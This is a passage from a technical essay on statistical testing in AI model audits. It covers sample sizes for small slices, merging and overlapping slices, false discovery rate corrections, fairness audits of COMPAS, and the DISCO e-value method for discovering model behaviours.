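Testing more items adds information about a small slice, which none of these methods does. Suppose the evaluators want an 80% chance of flagging a slice whose true failure rate is 10%, when the limit is 5%. They also need a p-value cutoff, which is 0.005 when BH has an FDR target of 5% and flags a tenth of the slices.

The observed rate must be 2.576 standard errors above 5% to reach a one-sided p-value of 0.005. For 80% power, the true rate must be a further 0.842 standard errors above that point. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/*n*) for a sound slice and √(0.10 × 0.90/*n*) for the failing one, and together the two distances have to span the gap of 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

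*n* = [(2.576 × √0.0475 + 0.842 × √0.09)/0.05]² = (0.814/0.05)² ≈ 265.

This calculation uses a bell-curve approximation, which slightly understates the number of items needed here. An exact binomial test on 265 items requires 24 failures and has a power of about 72%, so reaching 80% power takes about 300 items. The number needed depends heavily on the true failure rate. The bell-curve formula gives about 1,500 items for a rate of 7% and about 75 for a rate of 15%.

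The items also have to be independent. If each prompt appears in three wordings, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, evaluators need twice as many items, or about 530. AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 categories, so 265 independent prompts in each would come to about 83,000, compared with 5,694 now.

Evaluators can collect fewer items by following up only on slices where a first look suggests trouble. Suppose there are 200 slices with 25 items each, and 20 failing slices have a true failure rate of 10% while the 180 sound ones have a rate of 5%. Following up on every slice with at least two failures would keep about 15 of the failing slices and 64 of the sound ones. Collecting 265 new items for each of those 79 slices takes about 21,000 items, instead of 53,000 for all 200. The final audit would then flag about half of the 20 failing slices. With only the original 25 items per slice and a cutoff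 of 0.005, it would have flagged about 3% of them. The final p-values must use only the new items, because the old ones were used to select the slices.

### When to merge slices instead

Merging small slices requires no new data and gives each test more items. Ten slices of 25 items become one slice of 250, which needs 23 failures for a p-value of at most 0.005. If all ten have a true failure rate of 10%, the merged slice will have at least 23 failures about 70% of the time. Tested separately, each slice would need six failures in 25 items to meet the same threshold.

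The gain from merging disappears if the failures are concentrated in some of the slices. When one of the ten slices has a failure rate of 10% and the others are at 5%, the merged rate is 5.5% and the chance of a flag is about 1%. If five of the ten are at 10%, the chance is still only about 18%.

A flag on the merged slice means that the average failure rate across its items exceeds the limit, but it doesn't identify which original slice is responsible. That average may be all that matters if the ten slices are different wordings of requests for the same dangerous information. But if they are ten languages, an acceptable average could hide a high failure rate in one of them.

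Merging slices makes sense when they probably share a cause of failure and would get the same remedy. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results; otherwise they could hide a failing slice among sound ones. A rare harm serious enough to have its own limit should keep its own slice, and any extra test items should go to that slice first.

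## Slices that overlap or were found by searching

Most of the guarantees described so far require independent slices, and all of them assume that evaluators chose the slices without looking at the results. Audits often break both assumptions. A Swahili prompt about weapons belongs to both a language slice and a harm slice, so a chance failure on that prompt raises the failure rate of both. Software that searches for a model's weak spots reports slices because they looked bad, so their scores tend to make the model look worse than it is.

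### When slices share items

Suppose two sound slices have *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, share *k* of them, and have the same failure rate. The correlation between their scores is then *k*/√(*n*₁*n*₂). If a slice of 100 items lies entirely inside a slice of 400, the correlation is 100/√(100 × 400), or 0.5.

The short proof that BH limits the FDR doesn't work for overlapping slices, because their p-values are dependent. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that BH keeps its guarantee under positive regression dependence, which requires that a higher p-value for a sound slice never makes high p-values for other slices less likely. Under this condition, a sound slice that gets a low p-value by bad luck tends to do so when other slices also have low p-values, so the false flag makes up a smaller share of a longer list.

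Some comparisons create the opposite pattern. If evaluators test both whether a model does worse on men than on women and whether it does worse on women than on men, a low p-value in one test forces a high one in the other. Comparing every slice with the model's average failure rate can have a similar effect, because failures in one slice raise the average that the others have to exceed.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a correction that works under any dependence. BH can flag a sound slice whose p-value lies between (*r* − 1)α/*m* and *r*α/*m* only if the whole list has at least *r* flags. In the worst case the list has exactly *r*, and the false flag makes up 1/*r* of it. An exact p-value falls in that range with probability α/*m*. Adding up the ranges, one sound slice can contribute at most

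(α/*m*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)

to the FDR, instead of α/*m*. Dividing α by the sum in brackets before running BH restores the guarantee.

The sum is about 2.9 for ten slices, 5.2 for 100 and 6.3 for 300, so with 100 slices a 5% target becomes slightly less than 1%. In the ten-slice example, the third cutoff falls from 0.015 to 0.0051. Slice C's p-value of 0.0053 is just above that, so the procedure flags only A and B. Bonferroni flags the same two slices and is also valid under any dependence. With 100 slices, the Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff is higher than Bonferroni's only from the sixth flag onwards, so evaluators who expect fewer than six flags would do at least as well with Bonferroni.

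*The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) uses a correction of this kind when searching for overlapping regions of data where a deployed model has got worse. For each new item in a region, the method computes the share of the region's earlier items on which the model made a larger error. The region's p-value is twice the average of these shares. The doubling keeps the p-value valid even though all the new items are compared with the same earlier ones, but it makes the method very insensitive. Suppose a model used to fail on 5% of a region's items and now fails on all of them. With pass/fail results and ties broken at random, the average share is 2.5%, so the p-value is about 0.05 however many items there are. An ordinary comparison of two failure rates would detect far smaller changes.

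### Overlapping groups in a fairness audit

Pass/fail results often don't need the correction for overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proves that ordinary BH controls the FDR for such results in large samples, however the groups overlap, if the limit each group is tested against is known in advance.

The positive dependence comes from items that two slices share. If the slices have failure rates *a* and *b*, a failure on a shared item is above both rates, by 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, and a pass is below both, by *a* and *b*. The two deviations always have the same sign, so sharing items can only make the scores rise and fall together. This argument doesn't extend to graded answers, because a grade of 6 out of 10 could be above one slice's average and below the other's. For graded answers, the theorem covers only groups that share no items.

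Cherian and Candès calculate each group's p-value by resampling:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the audit data, at random and with replacement, and repeat this several hundred times.
2. In each new data set, calculate how far the group's excess is from its excess in the original data.
3. Take the median size of these differences and divide it by 0.674. The result is the standard error, because half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre.
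4. Subtract the tolerance from the original excess, divide by the standard error, and convert the result to a one-sided p-value.

The tolerance is in percentage points and comes off before the division, so large and small groups face the same one.

Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. They searched data on 6,781 people, in about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age, for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive is someone labelled high-risk who didn't reoffend within two years. Earlier work had found a higher rate among African-American defendants. With an FDR target of 10%, Cherian and Candès traced this disparity mainly to younger African-American defendants, and they also flagged nearly every other group under 25.

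The average came from the same data, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this audit. Simulations on census data suggest this matters little. With only 100 people per audit and a 10% target, the FDR was 4.5% in a task that met the theorem's assumptions and at most 0.3% in two that didn't. The rates were low because few groups were exactly at the limit.

No correction for dependence prevents overlapping slices from counting one failure several times. A second COMPAS audit searched for groups in which a high-risk label was correct less often than average, and it flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may describe one problem, but they count as three discoveries when the FDR is calculated. At a 10% target, ten overlapping flags for one real failure would leave room for one false flag elsewhere. If a reader then merged the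 ten into one, half of the list would be false.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resampling with a calculation. It gives every item a weight and finds the most nearly equal weights that would bring the group's excess down to the tolerance. The further these weights are from equal, the stronger the evidence that the group's excess is above the tolerance. In large samples, the resulting statistic for a group exactly at the tolerance is zero half the time and otherwise follows a known distribution, which gives the p-value. In simulations with two groups and 4,000 items, computing 2,000 confidence regions took less than a minute, compared with 35 minutes with resampling. With ten groups, it took 28 minutes, compared with 50 with resampling, although a simplified version of the calculation took about two seconds.

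However, Tang and colleagues prove FDR control only for groups that don't overlap, and the simulation that tested it had just two groups. They then applied the method to overlapping groups in the COMPAS data and flagged African-American men under 25. This analysis measured how often the software's high-risk label was correct. Their abstract instead says the group has a higher "positive prediction rate", which would mean that the software labels its members high-risk more often.

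Neither method suits very small slices. For pass/fail items, the empirical-likelihood statistic equals the ordinary binomial likelihood ratio. It gives slices F and H p-values of about 0.021, lower than the exact values of 0.028 and 0.034. With these lower p-values, BH with a 5% target would flag both slices. Exact tests, which leave both unflagged, are safer.

### Testing a slice on the data that revealed it

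Suppose software searches 500 candidate slices of 100 items each, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and reports the ten slices with the most failures. On average, about 14 of the 500 will have at least ten failures by chance. In about nine searches out of ten, every reported slice will have at least ten failures, and so a p-value of 0.028 or less. If the evaluators then run BH on the ten reported slices with a 5% target, it flags all ten, and every flag is false. The observed failure rates of the reported slices also average roughly 11%, about twice the true rate.

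The p-values are misleading because they are valid only for a slice chosen without looking at the results. One remedy is to run BH on all 500 candidates, which would flag nothing in at least 95% of such searches. But many searches have no definite number of candidates. Software can split people at any age and combine that split with any other feature, and a language model can keep generating new categories.

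Fresh data solves the problem even if the evaluators don't know how many candidate slices were searched. If they collect 100 new items for each of the ten slices, the search has no influence on the new results. A sound slice again has only a 2.8% chance of ten or more failures, and BH needs to correct for ten tests instead of 500. The items have to be new, because rewordings of the prompts that drew attention to a slice would probably fail again for the same reasons.

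When no new data is available, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the existing data in two. Evaluators can fit a decision tree to one part to find groups where the model does badly, then test those groups on the other part. The branches of a tree don't overlap, so this also removes the dependence between groups. But the split reduces power, which matters most for small slices. A slice of 100 items would have only about 50 left for the test.

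### Early work with Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, tried to control false alarms during the search. Their tool, Slice Finder, starts with slices defined by one feature, such as "married", and adds conditions to those that aren't already a problem. It ignores slices whose effect size is below a chosen threshold. The effect size is the gap between the model's average error on the slice and on the rest of the data, measured in standard deviations of the individual errors. For the remaining slices, the tool tests whether the gap could be due to chance.

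It corrects for multiple tests with alpha-investing, a method from earlier work by Foster and Stine. The evaluators start with a budget of permitted error, such as 5%. Each test uses up some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. Testing can continue until the budget runs out, so the evaluators don't need to know the number of tests in advance. The method limits the marginal FDR rather than the ordinary FDR.

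Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test because it assumes the clearest failures come first. It tests slices with fewer conditions first and, among those, larger slices before smaller ones. If an early test finds nothing, little or nothing remains for later tests, and the smallest slices are the most likely to be affected.

Chung and colleagues report that alpha-investing identified problem slices in census data slightly more accurately than Bonferroni or BH. Both alpha-investing and BH seem to have had more power than Bonferroni but also more false discoveries. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the paper also describes Bonferroni as having a high false discovery rate, which contradicts this.

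The more serious weakness is that Slice Finder filters slices by effect size and tests them on the same data. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, conventionally considered a small effect, and the model fails 5% of the remaining items. A slice of 100 items needs 11 failures to pass the filter. With 11 failures, its exact p-value is 0.011, so every slice of that size that passes the filter will also pass a test at the 5% level. The budget accounts for the tests but not for the many slices that the filter discarded.

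### Evidence that can accumulate

DISCO, a method from Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids this by collecting new data for every test. A language model proposes behaviours that another model might have, such as drawing orange cats unusually often, and then checks them with new queries. Each proposed behaviour amounts to a slice described in words that can be sampled on demand. The search can keep returning to promising behaviours. Ordinary p-values would not be valid under such a search, because an evaluator who keeps adding items and recalculating the p-value will eventually get a small one by luck.

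DISCO uses e-values instead. An e-value behaves like the money left after a fair bet against the null hypothesis that began with one dollar. If the null is true, nobody can expect to end up with more than a dollar, so a large sum is evidence against it. Madras and colleagues turn a p-value into an e-value with the formula

*E* = κ*p*^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluators choose beforehand. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. The e-values from successive batches of queries can be multiplied, like winnings staked again on the next bet. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The product remains a valid e-value even if the evaluators decided after each batch whether to continue.

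Given *K* hypotheses, the e-value version of BH, called e-BH, flags the *k* with the largest e-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th largest e-value is at least *K*/(*k*α). With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, flagging one requires an e-value of at least 200, while flagging five requires e-values of at least 40 each.

This rule keeps the FDR at or below α under any dependence. If the list has *R* flags, every flagged hypothesis has an e-value *E* of at least *K*/(*R*α), so 1/*R* is at most α*E*/*K*. Each false flag adds 1/*R* to the false share, and therefore at most α*E*/*K*. The expected value of *E* is at most 1 when the null is true, so each true null adds at most α/*K* on average, and all of them together add at most α. Dependence between the hypotheses doesn't affect this bound because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

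This protection reduces power when the data are already complete. In the ten-slice example with a 5% target and κ at 0.5, slice A has an e-value of about 35, but flagging a single slice requires an e-value of at least 200. The basic version of e-BH therefore flags nothing, while the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure flags A and B. Madras and colleagues recover some power by multiplying the e-values by a factor calculated from their known distribution under the null. There is still little reason to convert exact p-values to e-values when the set of slices is fixed.

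### How DISCO limits what the search can see

e-BH requires the number of hypotheses, *K*, or an upper limit on it, to be fixed in advance. A search with 900 queries in batches of 30 could test at most 30 behaviours. If it tests only 15 because some behaviours take more than one batch, setting *K* to 30 doubles the evidence needed for each flag. Setting *K* to 15 would invalidate the proof that e-BH controls the false discovery rate, because the number tested depends on the results.

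DISCO adds two restrictions that make it possible to use the actual number. The freezing rule permanently stops testing a behaviour once its e-value reaches a set maximum (50 in the main experiments) or it has had a set number of batches (three in the main experiments). Under the binning rule, the language model that chooses what to test next receives only a label of weak, moderate or strong for the evidence on each behaviour, not the exact results. It never receives the target model's answers. Separate calls write the queries and run the test, and the choice of statistical test is fixed before the first batch.

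Within a bin, the exact e-value can't influence how many other behaviours the search tries. The remaining danger is that a behaviour that isn't real reaches the maximum by luck. Madras and colleagues bound the FDR by

α*E*_A + *K*_max*P*_H.

For a true null whose e-value stays below the maximum, *E*_A is the largest expected e-value across the permitted numbers of batches. *P*_H is the probability that a true null's e-value reaches the maximum, and *K*_max is the largest number of hypotheses the search could test. With κ at 0.5, a maximum of 200, three batches and 30 hypotheses, the bound on the FDR is 5.2% for a nominal target of 5%. With κ at 0.2 and a maximum of 50, the bound is about 12%, so e-BH has to run at a stricter level to keep the FDR at 5%.

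The experiments used a tighter bound calculated after each run, which holds only if no true null reached the maximum. The chance that one did was at most about 4% on average in the text tasks and 2% in the image tasks. Adding this to the 10% target gives an overall limit of about 14% for text and 12% for images.

### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues ran two text tasks and three image tasks, with 400 to 900 queries each. In the text tasks, they looked for dishes whose recipes are longer in French or in English, and for topics on which a model doesn't hedge. In the image tasks, they looked for biases in the colour of cats and in which hand people use, and for patterns that a model can or can't complete symmetrically.

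Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with five methods that rely on a language model's judgement instead of statistical tests. The simplest, self-report, prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive, the investigator agent, keeps a log of every answer and uses it to choose further queries. They also ran e-BH on the output of each method, reserving half of the queries for the tests.

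Nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues estimated false discovery rates by replication. For every reported behaviour, they ran about 100 new queries and calculated a p-value. Their main estimate applies Storey's method to these p-values. They counted a discovery as true if its new p-value was 0.05 or less.

| Method | Text: FDR | Text: true discoveries per run | Images: FDR | Images: true discoveries per run |
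|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Self-report with e-BH | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Adaptive search with e-BH, *K* fixed | 1% | 4.4 | 0% | 4.1 |
| Separate e-value cutoffs, no correction | 1% | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 |
| DISCO | 0% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Madras and colleagues reported average false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95% for the five methods without tests. In individual settings, the rates ranged from 8% to 100%. Adding e-BH lowered most of the rates to about the target or below, but it cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

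The task on symmetrical patterns shows why the tests are useful. Self-report produced the claim that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 fails on complex patterns such as mazes, snowflakes and Chinese characters, but in the replication the model completed 99 out of 100 such patterns correctly. DISCO found that the same model has trouble with symbols stacked in a column, and it completed only 70 out of 100 of those correctly, well below the 90% reference rate.

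DISCO made about 60% to 70% more true discoveries than the adaptive search with a fixed *K*. This is the fairest comparison because the two methods are otherwise similar. DISCO's lead over the other methods with e-BH is harder to interpret because those had a preset maximum list length. Hiding results from the search did no visible harm. In the text tasks, the version with three bins averaged 8.9 true discoveries, while a version that could see exact e-values averaged 5.3, partly because the latter has to meet a different bound.

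These tasks were a weak test of FDR control. The method with separate cutoffs flagged any behaviour whose e-value reached 10, without correcting for the number of behaviours, yet its FDR was only about 1%. In a synthetic search where real effects were rare, the same method exceeded the target FDR and DISCO didn't. The language models in the main experiments probably proposed so many real behaviours that there were few true nulls to flag. An audit of a model with few failures would be more like the synthetic search.

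Replication also wouldn't catch a consistent grading error, because the same language model proposed the behaviour, wrote the new queries and set up the grading. And e-BH didn't always bring the measured FDR down to 10%. It was still 29% for self-report with e-BH in the task on left- and right-handed people. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of these behaviours were poorly specified. The guarantee applies to the queries that the test sampled, and a vague description can lead to quite different queries the next time.

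### Why the sample sizes now depend on the results

In the recipe task, DISCO could give a behaviour 30, 60 or 90 queries. A very clear case could stop after 30 if its e-value had reached 50. The search also dropped any behaviour whose e-value fell below 0.99, so unpromising cases often stopped after 30 too. Doubtful cases got 60 or 90. This uses queries efficiently, but it makes a behaviour's sample size depend on its earlier results.

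Suppose evaluators use a simpler rule, testing every slice with 25 items and adding 25 more if they see at least two failures. Suppose also that every slice has a true failure rate of exactly 5%, which is the limit. About 36% of the slices go on to 50 items, and their observed failure rate averages 7.5%. The slices that stop at 25 items average 2.3%. A plot of failure rate against size would therefore show a strong relationship, with larger slices failing more often, solely because of the evaluators' rule.

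The p-values are distorted in the same way. If every slice had 50 items from the start, a sound slice would have a 3.8% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Among sound slices that reach 50 items under this rule, the chance is 9.7%. Across all sound slices it is about 3.5%, because those that stopped early can't have a low p-value. Ordinary BH ignores size, so it might be unaffected in this case, but a method that gives 50-item slices a higher weight or analyzes them separately would be affected.

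HART and HAMT would have the same difficulty. Even HAMT, which allows for a link between size and failure, assumes that a slice's score differs from its true failure rate only by ordinary sampling error. Here every 50-item slice had at least two failures in its first 25 items, so that assumption no longer holds. HAMT would include the excess failures in its estimate of the true failure rate, making 50-item slices appear more prone to failure.

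Stopping early on clear cases also distorts the estimates of severity. A behaviour that reaches the maximum after one batch probably had an unusually bad batch, so its observed rate will tend to be higher than its true rate. If the evaluators rank the flagged behaviours by observed rate, those with the fewest queries may rank highest for this reason alone.

The e-values from the search remain valid, so evaluators can use e-BH to decide what to flag. To rank the flagged behaviours, or to apply any method that accounts for size, they should collect a new sample for each one and analyse only the new data. Madras and colleagues' replication with 100 new queries per behaviour would serve this purpose. The new samples can differ in size. A behaviour that could cause grave harm might get 1,000 queries, as long as the evaluators set that number before seeing any new results.
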